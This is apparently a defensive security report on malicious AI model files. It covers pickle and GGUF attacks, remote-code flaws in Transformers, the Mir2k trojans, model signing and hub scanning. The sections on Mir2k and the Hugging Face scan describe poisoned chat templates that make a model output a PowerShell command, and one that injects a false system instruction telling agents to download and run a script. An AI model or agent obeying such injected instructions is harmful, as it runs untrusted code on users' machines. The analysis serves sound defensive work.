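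Restricted loading also rejects some harmless models, because many libraries save their own kinds of object alongside the weights. *PickleBall* (Kellas et al., 2025) found that 44.9 per cent of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle, and that restrictive loading policies could not load 15 per cent of those. Users must then approve more functions, find another copy or give up on the model, and many will be tempted to switch the protection off instead.

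PickleBall tries to reject fewer harmless models by creating a separate policy for each machine-learning library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which functions its models need, then allows only those functions when somebody loads a model. In experiments, PickleBall rejected every malicious model and loaded 79.8 per cent of the harmless ones. The best existing loader accepted 22 per cent fewer harmless models. Rejecting one harmless model in five is tolerable for a company that can investigate each failure, but awkward for a hub with millions of models.

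Attackers can also misuse a permitted function. Gilkarov and Dubin describe a technique, demonstrated by the security researcher Peng Zhou, in which a pickle file calls only a trusted library function, which then opens a second pickle file without restrictions. To prevent this, whoever writes the policy has to know what each approved function does internally.

### What safetensors stores and refuses

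A safetensors file contains no instructions to run, so there are none to restrict. Its first eight bytes give the length of the header, a plain-text table that lists each tensor's name, number format, dimensions, and start and end positions. Everything after the header is raw numbers.

The loader requires the tensors to fill the data area exactly, so it rejects a file with extra bytes at the end, as Düzgün points out. If the header lists one tensor from byte 0 to byte 400 and another from byte 400 to byte 600, the loader accepts a data area of 600 bytes and rejects one of 700.

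These checks examine only the layout of the file, not the values of the weights. A weight with malware in its last two bytes is still a valid 32-bit number in the right place, and so is a weight that carries part of a MaleficNet signal. An attacker could also store data in the header's descriptive text or in an extra, unused tensor. But loading the file can't start any of these payloads, so the attacker has to deliver the extraction routine separately.

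According to Casey and colleagues, safetensors can't save a model's architecture. The loading software has to get that from other files in the repository, and some of those can run code.

### Code elsewhere in the repository

Hugging Face's Transformers library already contains Python code for common architectures, so a model's configuration file usually needs only settings such as the number of layers. For less common designs, a repository can include its own Python files. Transformers should run these only if the user sets the trust_remote_code option to True.

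According to ThreatRoundup, the ARTEX agent, which published fake models in November 2026, exploited this option. Using safetensors for the weights would not have protected anyone who had turned the option on.

The option is off by default, but in 2026 researchers found several ways to run code anyway. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes one of them, CVE-2026-4372. Transformers copied every entry in a model's configuration file into its own internal settings, one of which could point to a software package on Hugging Face. A malicious entry made the library download the attacker's package and run it without a warning.

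The flaw affected Transformers versions 4.56.0 to 5.2, and only on machines that had an optional package called kernels. Version 5.3.0 fixed it on 4 March 2026, about six months after the vulnerable code first appeared. Pluto Security counts roughly 232 million downloads of the affected versions in that period. The 1.7 million downloads of kernels are probably a better guide to how many installations were at risk. Neither number counts machines, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Nearly three months after the fix, about 23 per cent of weekly Transformers downloads were still of vulnerable versions.

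*CVE-2026-5241*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a more direct failure, in which the configuration of a LightGlue model loaded with Transformers 5.2.0 could override the user's choice to forbid remote code.

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, had similar problems. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three vulnerabilities that arose because the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. One attack depended on changing the configuration file between two requests about 0.3 seconds apart. An attacker would find it hard to time this change for a chosen victim, but one with a popular repository could switch the file back and forth and catch some users by chance. Version 0.38.0, released on 1 May, moved the check to the point where the library loads the code.

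A less serious flaw lasted longer. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) warns that Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save a repository's Python files before asking the user for permission. The library did not run the files without consent, but a user who refused could still end up with the attacker's code in a local folder.

Deleting a repository's Python files removes some of these risks without relying on the option. But it would not have stopped CVE-2026-4372, because the attacker's package could be in a different repository. A defender also has to rewrite the configuration file, keeping only entries that the architecture is known to need, and load the model without a network connection.

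### Building a new file

Content disarm and reconstruction applies this principle to the whole download. Companies already use it for email attachments and uploaded documents. The defender treats every file as if it were malicious, copies out the parts known to be necessary and builds a new file from them. For a model, this takes four steps.

1. **Parse the file in isolation.** A program reads the original on a machine or in a virtual machine with no network connection and nothing worth stealing. For a pickle file, it uses a restricted loader. Isolation is worthwhile even for formats without instructions, because the software that reads them can have flaws. *Bleeding Llama* describes one in Ollama, a program for running language models locally. A GGUF file could declare a tensor larger than the data it contained, and when Ollama converted the file to another precision, the result included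 leftover contents of the computer's memory. Anyone who quantises an untrusted file as a defence should therefore do that in isolation too.

2. **Copy the tensors.** The program works out from the architecture which tensors the model should have and what their dimensions should be. It copies those and stops if one is missing or has the wrong shape. It leaves out any tensor that the architecture does not use.

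3. **Drop or rewrite the rest.** Scripts and descriptive text can go. The model still needs its configuration and, if it is a language model, its tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. The defender rebuilds these from a list of permitted entries or takes them from the original developer.

4. **Test the result.** A program can compare every tensor in the new file with the original, bit by bit. The defender then gives both versions the same inputs, still in isolation. Since the weights are identical, a clear difference in the outputs points to a mistake in the configuration or tokenizer, or to something in the original that was altering its behaviour.

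The main drawback is the labour. Somebody has to maintain the list of permitted entries for every architecture, and a model that depends on its own Python code won't run until somebody reviews or rewrites that code.

### Gilkarov and Dubin's experiments with pickle files

Gilkarov and Dubin built a tool that keeps the weights from pickle and PyTorch files and discards the rest. Most restricted loaders check a function when the file imports it, and abandon the whole file if the function is forbidden. Gilkarov and Dubin's "safe-unpickler" checks when the file calls the function, and can take the arguments into account. If it blocks a call, it can sometimes still load the harmless parts of the file. The tool then saves what it recovers as a new pickle or safetensors file.

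They tested the tool and two existing restricted loaders on 129 benign PyTorch models for images, text and audio, and on 61 malicious files that other researchers had collected from Hugging Face. All three loaded every benign model and blocked every attack. The existing loaders recovered nothing from the malicious files, while the new tool loaded 9 of the 26 plain pickle files and 10 of the 35 PyTorch files.

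The table sorts the malicious files by the rating they received from Fickling, a program that analyses pickle files without running them.

| Fickling rating before treatment | Malicious files | Files that loaded after blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 5, overtly malicious | 35 | 2 |
| 4, likely overtly malicious | 14 | 9 |
| 3, likely unsafe | 12 | 8 |

Recovery was rare among the most obviously malicious files. Some of these may have contained no usable model, since an attacker can replace the object with a command. Fickling gives ordinary PyTorch models a rating of 3, so 12 of the 61 malicious files were rated no worse than ordinary ones. This supports treating every file the same way, whatever a scanner reports.

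The perfect blocking rate is less impressive than it sounds because, as Gilkarov and Dubin acknowledge, blocking depends entirely on the policy. A loader that refuses to call a function will stop any attack that needs it, but new attacks may use functions that the policy allows, so the policy needs regular updates. In their tests, the tool did block the attacks in two of Zhou's files, which were designed to get past Hugging Face's checks, and it loaded the remaining contents of both.

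The partial recovery is new, but its practical value is unclear. Gilkarov and Dubin tested whether a file loaded, but not whether the recovered model still gave correct answers. An organisation that finds a hidden command in a model may also prefer to delete the whole model, since whoever added the command could have tampered with the weights too. The design also includes Dubin's earlier method of disarming weights, but Gilkarov and Dubin left it out of their evaluation.

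### What a moving-target defence adds

Rebuilding a file does not reveal whether somebody altered the weights after the publisher released them. Gilkarov and Dubin address this with what they call a moving-target defence, a security method that keeps changing what an attacker would need to know. *AI-MTD*, a later version of their work, describes the procedure and its assumptions in more detail.

The publisher's software shuffles the weights randomly and records a mapping that can restore their order. It stores the mapping separately from the weights, signs both, and calculates a hash of the weights. The recipient's software checks the signature and hash, gets the mapping from an online service that verifies who is asking, and restores the order of the weights. Someone who steals only the model file gets weights in the wrong places, and changing the file triggers an alert.

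The process left all 129 models unchanged. The researchers then altered the low-order bits of the protected models to simulate hidden malware, and the software detected the change in every one. Any hash check should do the same, because the detection relies on the hash and not on the rearrangement, which adds secrecy.

Gilkarov and Dubin compared the method with Fernet, a standard encryption scheme. For models of about 2,500 megabytes, rearranging the weights took 0.11 seconds and encrypting them took 17.9 seconds. Saving a protected model took about four seconds longer than saving an ordinary one. Unlike an encrypted file, a protected model stays in a recognisable model format, so a hub can display details such as the number of parameters.

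This method does not protect against a malicious publisher. If the publisher hid malware in the weights before protecting the model, the recipient's software would restore it. Reordering neurons works as a defence because the original order is never restored, whereas this method restores every weight exactly. It also requires publishers and recipients to use the same system and trust the service that holds the mapping. For models without this protection, which include nearly all those on public hubs, Gilkarov and Dubin use content disarm and reconstruction instead.

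### The Mir2k trojans

The Mir2k case of November 2026 involved GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp and many other programs for running language models at home. GGUF packs almost everything into one file, which starts with a header and a metadata table, followed by a table of tensors, some padding and the weights. The file has no pickle instructions. JFrog knows of only one case in which loading a GGUF file could run code, a flaw in versions of the llama-cpp-python library before 0.2.72.

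The metadata usually includes a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. It marks which words came from the user and which from the model. It can also add instructions that never appear in the chat window. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warned about malicious templates in July 2025. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) described tests of the technique on 18 models and four programs that run them.

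Mir2k combined a template of this kind with a weakness in how programs read GGUF files. The tables give the position of every tensor, and programs such as llama.cpp read those positions and ignore anything after the last tensor. An attacker can append executable code there without affecting the model.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the new Mir2k account created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected companies to release soon. The other two offered "uncensored" language models, uploaded on 22 and 24 November. Each model file had an 11.47-megabyte Windows trojan after the weights, but the chat templates were harmless at that stage.

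In one file, the trojan was an ordinary Windows program followed by about half a megabyte of filler, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other file, the attacker had compressed the trojan, which removed the byte patterns that scanners use to recognise a program.

On 26 November, the attacker replaced both templates. The new ones contained instructions for the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. A user who ran that line would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the attacker changed the templates again about nine hours later. The first version of the command looked for the model in one folder, while the second searched the user's whole profile.

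This is a simple way to deliver an extraction routine. The attacker needed no access to the victim's machine because the model printed the routine and the user ran it. Loading the model or chatting with it was harmless.

According to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026), the trojan stole passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave, though it could not read entries protected by Chrome's newer encryption. It also targeted two cryptocurrency wallets, recorded keystrokes, monitored the screen and webcam, and mined the cryptocurrency Monero when the computer was idle. A scheduled task restarted it every ten minutes, and it marked itself as essential to Windows so that ending its process would crash the machine.

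### What the scan of Hugging Face found

Düzgün, who publishes through a project called Malspark, scanned Hugging Face's 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November. Düzgün analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them and found five malicious models, which came from two accounts.

| Account | Model | Downloads by 27 November | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated | 1,488 | Trojan after the weights, altered template |
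| Mir2k | Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored | 458 | Compressed trojan after the weights, altered template |
| timdedid | Three identical copies of a Qwen3 1.7B model | 482 in total | Altered template only |

The timdedid models targeted AI agents, programs in which a language model can run commands on the user's behalf. If the latest message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction for any agent with access to PowerShell to download a script and run it in a hidden window. This could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to carry it out. Düzgün could not retrieve the script, so its purpose is unknown.

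The figure behind Düzgün's headline of more than 2,400 victims is the number of downloads, 2,428. One person may download a model several times, and most people who downloaded one may never have run the command. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the trojan without the template that triggers it. Nobody has published a count of infected computers. There may also be more than five malicious models, since a scan finds only what matches its rules.

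Most of what is known about the case comes from Düzgün, who also wrote the tool recommended as a remedy. Others have confirmed parts of it. Cornelißen checked on 29 November and found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. A copy of a timdedid model was still available from Ollama's library, with 173 downloads, and its hash matched the one in Düzgün's analysis. The match confirms that the file existed and had spread to a second hub, but it is not an independent analysis of the trojan.

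### Rebuilding a GGUF file with gguf-radar

Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, looks for suspicious templates and hidden bytes without running the model. Finding appended data needs only simple arithmetic, because the tables show where the weights should end:

expected end = start of the data area + end of the farthest tensor.

Suppose the data area of a 5-gigabyte model starts at byte 6,000,000 and its last tensor ends 5,020,000,000 bytes later. The useful part of the file ends at byte 5,026,000,000. If the file is 5,037,470,000 bytes long, it contains 11.47 megabytes that the model does not use. Compressing or disguising those bytes does not help the attacker, because this check compares only lengths. A program can run the check by reading the tables at the start of the file, without downloading the weights.

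gguf-radar cleans a file by writing a new one with the same weights and without the hidden data. Düzgün identifies four places in a GGUF file where data can be hidden. Mir2k used two of them, the chat template and the space after the last tensor, and Düzgün reproduced attacks on the other two in a laboratory. Düzgün says the tool cleans all four. Cornelißen did not test the tool and advises users to inspect its code and run it in isolation, because it had been public for only two days.

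Cutting off the extra bytes would disarm the Mir2k models but not the timdedid ones, whose attack is entirely in the template. Removing the template can make a model respond badly, because it no longer receives conversations in the format it was trained on. ThreatRoundup recommends loading the model with a separate, reviewed template. The safest source is the original model's developer, because Pillar Security found that a repository can display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one.

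Software also has to keep using the rebuilt copy. If it fetches the model from the hub again, it may get a newer version with a different template, as happened to anyone who updated a Mir2k model on 26 November. Pinning the model to a specific version prevents this.

### Why stripping comes before changing the weights

Many tools that quantise, prune or reorder a model load it first, which is unsafe if the file is a malicious pickle and the loader is unrestricted. The defender should therefore extract the tensors in isolation, save them as safetensors and use only the new file from then on.

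Changing the weights first can also make an unsafe file seem safe. When llama.cpp quantises a GGUF model, it writes a new file from the tensors and copies the metadata across. This would remove a trojan from the end of a Mir2k file but keep the chat template. The model would still print its PowerShell line, which would no longer find the trojan. A quantised timdedid model would be as dangerous as before, because its template does not depend on anything hidden in the file.

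Once the new file is ready, the defender can quantise the weights, overwrite their low-order bits or reorder the neurons. This second stage protects against a program that reaches the machine separately and extracts a payload from the weights. No known attack outside the laboratory has worked that way, so a user with time for only one stage gains more from stripping the file. Doing both adds little work for a company that already quantises its models, provided it starts from a 16-bit safetensors file. Most GGUF files contain already quantised weights, and rounding them again can reduce accuracy further.

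The defender should test the model after stripping the file and again after changing the weights. After stripping, every tensor should match the original exactly. Once the weights are deliberately changed, they will no longer match, so the defender has to measure accuracy or compare the model's outputs instead. Stripping first lets the defender tell whether a fault came from a bad configuration file or from damage to the weights.

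The original file should not remain in a download folder or shared cache. If the inspection found nothing, the defender can delete it. If the inspection found malware, Cornelißen advises taking the file out of use but keeping it until the security team has decided whether it needs the evidence.

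## Signatures, fixed versions and records of origin

Recipients who can't tell whether somebody has tampered with a model can strip the file and change its weights as a precaution. Another approach is to verify that the file is exactly the one a trusted publisher released. For this purpose, Wang and colleagues proposed in *EvilModel 2.0* that software check a supplier's certificate before loading a model. They did not specify what the certificate should contain, but several companies have since developed a standard that works similarly.

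Signing a model lets a recipient detect any later change to it, including a payload that does not affect accuracy. It does not help if the publisher signed a model that already contained malware.

### How a publisher signs a model

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Identical files always give the same number, but changing a single bit, even a low-order bit of one weight, changes about half of the hash's bits on average.

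A published hash offers limited protection, because an attacker who can replace a model on a website can often replace the hash beside it too. A digital signature solves this problem because the publisher signs the model with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard that combines hashes and signatures. Maruseac, Wickens and their colleagues, who work at Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA, developed the standard through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The process has five steps.

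1. The publisher's software calculates a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
3. It signs the whole manifest.
4. The publisher releases the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay unchanged.
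5. The recipient's software checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. Only then does it load the model.

Files have to be verified before they are loaded because a malicious pickle file can run code during loading. The manifest also has to cover every file. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes signing only some files, such as the weights, as common practice, which leaves an attacker free to alter templates and metadata. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack in that paper. A GGUF file contains both the chat template and the weights, so a single hash covers both.

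The standard works with ordinary long-lived keys, but a thief who copies one can sign models until the owner finds out. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source software-signing project Sigstore, recommends a method that avoids them. The publisher's training software proves its identity through an existing login service and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, which the publisher can monitor for models that a rogue insider has signed in its name. Proof of the log entry lets users verify the model after the certificate expires.

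### Who signs and who verifies

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite language models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF has worked with the model hub Kaggle on a prototype that signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's identity on the hub.

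Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and verifying it at every later step, including upload to a hub, deployment and use in another training run. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature would also cover a payload inserted between training and signing. A signature identifies who published a copy, which may not be who trained the model. For example, NVIDIA's signature on the copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 in its catalogue does not prove that the copy matches Meta's original.

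Most users still have to verify signatures themselves. NVIDIA's NIM software, which runs models, automatically compares the checksums of downloaded files, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes signature verification as a separate step for the user. IBM also gives users a command to verify signatures, and Red Hat does the same for a packaged Granite model.

Companies that run many models on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across groups of servers, can automate the check with a tool that Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduced. However, Kliukovkin (2026) points out in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that the tool checks only the workloads an administrator has marked, and says ordinary model downloads are still verified manually.

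Most of the evidence of adoption is therefore about publishers. NVIDIA's announcement does not include the number of customers who verify signatures or any case in which verification stopped a tampered model.

### How long verification takes

Most of the work is hashing, because the software has to read every byte of the model. Kliukovkin timed downloads of 14 and 140 gigabyte files, about the size of language models with 7 and 70 billion 16-bit parameters. The test compared hashing the data as it arrived with rereading the finished file to hash it.

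| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash after download | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added almost no time. Hashing afterwards added nearly 20 minutes for the larger file, because the file did not fit in the machine's memory and the software had to read it all from disk again. Most of that delay came from the disk, which was limited to 125 mebibytes per second and so took about 18 minutes to read 140 gigabytes.

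*Modelstamp* (2026), a tool that verifies models before loading them, took 3.3 seconds for a one-gibibyte file. At that rate, 140 gigabytes would take about seven minutes. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, likewise give a time of several minutes for a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor, and propose hashing on graphics processors instead.

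These figures exclude checking the signature itself. Kliukovkin did not measure that step but notes that the computation it requires does not depend on the model's size.

### When somebody else takes over a model's name

Most software fetches a Hugging Face model by an address that combines the owner's account name and the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted account and upload a new model at the old address. Any program that still used that address would then download the new owner's model.

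The problem is harder to notice if the original owner moved the model before deleting the account. Suppose a company buys another and transfers the acquired company's models to a new account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, so programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If an attacker later registers the old account name and uploads a model there, the redirection stops and those programs receive the attacker's version.

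Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found models whose owners' accounts no longer existed in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both services let customers deploy Hugging Face models. For each service, the researchers registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model containing a remote-control program. When the service deployed the model, they gained access to the environment that ran it.

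They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models at addresses an attacker could take over. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning every day for models with missing owners and blocking their deployment on Vertex AI.

### Fixing the revision and keeping a copy

Hugging Face keeps a history of each model's saved versions, or revisions, and gives each revision its own identifier. A program that downloads a model by name alone gets the latest revision. Saraf and Balassiano recommend specifying an exact revision, so the program keeps using the same one even if the owner uploads a new one. If an attacker takes over the model's address, the specified revision will normally be missing from the new repository, so the download fails instead of delivering the attacker's model.

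To fix a model's version, the user has to specify the revision's full identifier, because a label such as "main" or "latest" can later point to a different version. The user still relies on the hub to return the right files, so a cautious user also records the files' hashes or verifies the publisher's signature.

A fixed revision is no safer than it was when the user chose it. Fixing a Mir2k model to its version of 24 November would have avoided the malicious template that was added two days later, but that version's file already contained the trojan. The user should inspect the model before fixing the revision, and again before moving to a newer one.

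For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano advise scanning and verifying the model, then copying it to storage that the organisation controls. Programs then load the model from this internal mirror without contacting the public hub. The mirror also keeps the model available if its owner deletes it. The organisation has to pay for the storage and decide when to accept updates, since an old copy may contain flaws that an update would fix. It should also store the hashes where people who can change the mirror cannot edit them.

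### A file replaced in two and a half seconds

*Pickle in the Middle*, from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, describes a flaw in the software that customers used to upload their own models to Vertex AI. The software first placed the model in a storage folder whose name an attacker could predict from the customer's project ID and region. It checked whether a folder with that name existed but not who owned it, so an attacker could create the folder in advance and receive the upload.

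In the researchers' test, a program monitoring the folder detected the new model after 0.8 seconds and had replaced it with a malicious one after 1.4 seconds. Vertex AI read the replacement 2.5 seconds after the upload. When the customer deployed the model, the attacker's code ran. Google completed its fixes in April 2026.

Verifying the model before uploading it would not have helped, because the customer's copy was genuine. The customer could have detected the swap by recording the hash before the upload and comparing it with the hash of the file that Vertex AI was about to load. The malicious file was also larger than the original, at 2,945 bytes instead of 601, but checking the size is less reliable than comparing hashes because an attacker can overwrite low-order bits without changing the size.

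The table shows how three common checks would handle other replacements, assuming that the user fixed the revision before the attack and knows who should have signed the model.

| What happened | Hash on the download page | Fixed revision | Publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody altered the file during the download | Detects it | Detects it only if the software also checks hashes | Detects it |
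| An attacker uploaded a new version and changed the listed hash | Misses it | Avoids the new version | Detects it |
| An attacker registered the publisher's abandoned account name | Misses it | Download fails | Detects it |
| An attacker stole the publisher's account and uploaded a new version | Misses it | Avoids the new version | Detects it unless the thief can also sign |
| The publisher hid a payload before the first release | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

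### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature proves that whoever controlled a particular key or account signed those exact files. In Kliukovkin's words, it verifies "provenance, not intent", so a malicious publisher can sign malware. If a hub signed every upload automatically, the fake OpenAI model that HiddenLayer found would have had a valid signature from the account that uploaded it.

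The recipient therefore has to specify which signer to accept. IBM's instructions for its Granite models, for example, give the exact email address that should appear in the signature. An attacker who copied a model could also copy the instructions and change the address, so users should get the address from IBM's website, not from the download page.

Sigstore's short-lived certificates leave no lasting key to steal, but a thief who takes over the publisher's login account can request a new certificate. The transparency log would show the resulting signature, but only a publisher who monitors the log would notice it. With automatic signing, the thief might need only the publisher's hub account. If a hub identified signers only by account name, someone who took over an abandoned name could also sign as its previous owner. Identifying signers by a permanent account number that the hub never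 reuses would prevent this.

Kliukovkin describes further weaknesses in the course of proposing automatic verification for KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes:

- An attacker who controls the storage can replace a model with an older version that the publisher also signed. If the publisher withdrew that version because it contained malware, its signature is still valid. Software should therefore check the expected model name and version as well as the signer.
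- The attacker can simply delete the signature. The software must then stop, because a warning that still lets the model load gives no protection.
- Another program on the machine can change the files after verification and before loading. Making the verified copy read-only reduces this risk, but an administrator's account may still be able to alter it.

Signing also depends on the security of the publisher's systems. In its recommendation, Google assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. If an attacker inserts a payload there before the first signature, the publisher will sign the infected model.

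### Verifying first, modifying second and signing again

Any change to the weights, including reordering them, produces a file that no longer matches the publisher's signature. Copying unchanged weights from a pickle file into a safetensors file has the same effect, because the file's bytes change.

The defender should verify the original files first, then strip and modify them in isolation and test the new version. Finally, the defender should hash the new files and sign them with the organisation's own key. Other machines in the organisation accept only files with that signature.

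The new signature protects against payloads inserted after neutralisation. Someone who breaks into the internal mirror could hide malware in the low-order bits of a cleaned model, but the hash would no longer match. The organisation should sign on a different machine from the one that opened the untrusted file, because malware that escaped during stripping might otherwise be able to use the signing key.

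Spoczynski and Melara point out that every round of fine-tuning, quantisation or pruning requires new hashes and a new signature. They reduce the work with a Merkle tree, a structure that hashes a model in pieces and combines the hashes in stages until one remains. If fine-tuning changes only one layer, the software can recalculate the hashes that depend on that layer and reuse the rest. This saves little time after quantisation or a complete reordering, because nearly every piece has changed.

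### Recording where a model came from

A bill of materials can show which original a modified model came from, which a signature on the modified version does not. It is a machine-readable list of a product's components. For a model, it may include the original weights, the training data, the software and each later modification. If somebody discovers malware in a popular model, an organisation can search these records for every version derived from it.

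*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) compares several formats. CycloneDX ML-BOM lists a model's components. A draft internet standard submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force goes further and records hashes of the original weights, the quantised file and the quantisation tool, as well as how far each layer may differ from the original.

That last measure would do little against malware hidden in low-order bits, which barely affect a parameter's value. A record can also be false. A signature shows who made the record, but to check that it is true, somebody has to repeat the modification and compare the results.

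For quantisation or zeroing low-order bits, the record can safely include everything needed to repeat the work. For reordering, however, the random seed that lets an auditor reproduce the shuffle would also let an attacker restore the weights' original order and recover the payload. An organisation that reorders its models should keep the seed secret or delete it, and record only the hashes and the method.

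### Checking a quantised model from somebody else

Many people download models that a third party has already quantised. The developer's signature does not cover the quantised version, and a signature from the person who quantised it would not prove that it was made from the original without other changes. Liu and Tsai therefore want whoever modifies a model to sign a full record of the inputs, so that others can repeat the conversion and check that they get the same file, bit for bit.

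In August 2026, researchers examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained model files. None of the 198 recorded enough about the conversion software and the system that built it for a verifier to repeat the conversion from the records alone. The underlying weights and any calibration data appeared to be available for 148 of them.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. Using only the models' description pages, they reproduced one. After adding two details missing from those pages, they reproduced seven on a computer with an x86 processor, the type that Intel and AMD make. The details were the number format the publisher had chosen for each tensor and a setting that determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third.

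This setting matters because llama.cpp tries slightly different scales for each group of weights, and a tiny rounding difference can make it choose another scale and store different weights. Making the software round the same way on every computer raised one model's perplexity only from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. As of September 2026, llama.cpp did not use this option by default.

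The publisher also has to supply the calibration data, which the software uses to determine which weights matter most. When Liu and Tsai recalculated this data from the same text, the values differed by about 0.005 per cent. Using the recalculated values changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

Without an exact match, a verifier has to decide whether the differences come from rounding or tampering. Liu and Tsai estimate that in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an attacker could make about two million of the smallest possible changes to weights before their statistical test would distinguish them from ordinary variation. At one payload bit per change, those changes could hold about 250 kilobytes, more than ten times the size of the Stuxnet sample in the MaleficNet experiments. If everyone's software produced the same file, a single change would reveal the tampering.

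An exact match still does not show that the model was free of malware before quantisation. If the 16-bit original contains a payload that survives rounding, an untampered conversion will reproduce it, and so will any repeat conversion run as a check.

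## Checks by model hubs and scanners

Checking a signature or repeating a conversion cannot reveal malware that the publisher put in the model from the start, so somebody has to inspect the model's contents. A model hub is well placed to do this because one inspection can protect everyone who downloads the model. The hub also decides who may upload models, which formats to accept, what warnings to show users and how quickly to remove suspicious models.

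Automatic scanners catch many malicious pickle files, but in 2026 they repeatedly missed harmful Python scripts published alongside a model or instead of one. Payloads hidden in a model's weights are harder to find. Researchers have built detectors that can find payloads hidden by some methods, but on a hub with millions of models, even a very accurate detector would raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

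### What Hugging Face checks

Wang and colleagues wanted hubs to verify uploaders' identities and inspect their files strictly. Hugging Face does some inspection but little identity verification. It gives verified organisations a badge, but accounts without one can publish just as freely. Scanners from outside companies, including Protect AI and JFrog, examine the uploads. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the hub's documentation warns that pickle files can run code. The hub still accepts them.

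A model can go online before the scanners have finished. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a fake language model that had been available for three days when its discoverer looked at the scan results. Every scanner had either reported no issue or still had the file in its queue. Hugging Face could partly address this by holding each new file until all scans were complete, but publishers would then have to wait for the scans before each update went online.

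Weak verification also makes impersonation easy. Wood and Stringer observe that unofficial publishers are common on hubs and that the malicious ones look much like the rest. The fake OpenAI model that HiddenLayer found in May 2026 had a description copied almost word for word from the real release. A hub could compare each new description with those of verified publishers and inspect near copies from other accounts. Many honest people reuse the original description when they upload a converted model, so a prominent link to the official version would be fairer than a ban on near copies.

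Once a model is online, hubs rely heavily on outsiders to report problems, and they do not treat all doubtful models the same way. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that the hub had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained. In July it hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags showed that someone had removed their safety restrictions. These models are not malware, but the Mir2k attacker used two of them as bait.

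Cornelißen points out that disabling a repository leaves the file on the computer of everyone who has already downloaded it. The hub could notify users who were logged in when they downloaded the model, but it has no way to contact the others.

### How a pickle scanner works

A pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without carrying them out. It checks the name of every function the file would import against either a blocklist of functions known to be dangerous, such as those that run operating-system commands, or an allowlist of the few functions that model files normally need. A scanner with an allowlist treats any function not on the list as suspicious.

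A scanner with a blocklist ignores a function that is on neither list, while a scanner with an allowlist flags it. Python and its add-on libraries contain many thousands of functions, and some that look harmless can be used to call a dangerous one. The maintainers of a blocklist have to identify all of these before an attacker does. An allowlist doesn't require this, but it leads the scanner to flag harmless files that use less common libraries. Restricted loaders have the same drawback.

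Gilkarov and Dubin collected Fickling's ratings for 61 malicious files. A hub with a threshold of 4 would have flagged 49 of them, or 80 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 3 would have flagged all 61, but also ordinary PyTorch models. Even the 80 per cent may be optimistic for new attacks, because other researchers had already found these files.

### Files that a scanner cannot read properly

A scanner also has to interpret a file the same way as the program that will load it. In 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious PyTorch models on Hugging Face that were compressed in the 7z format instead of the usual ZIP. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them, so a victim would have had to unpack them first. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a trial of a new technique rather than a finished attack, but they contained working malware that gave the attacker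 remote control of the machine.

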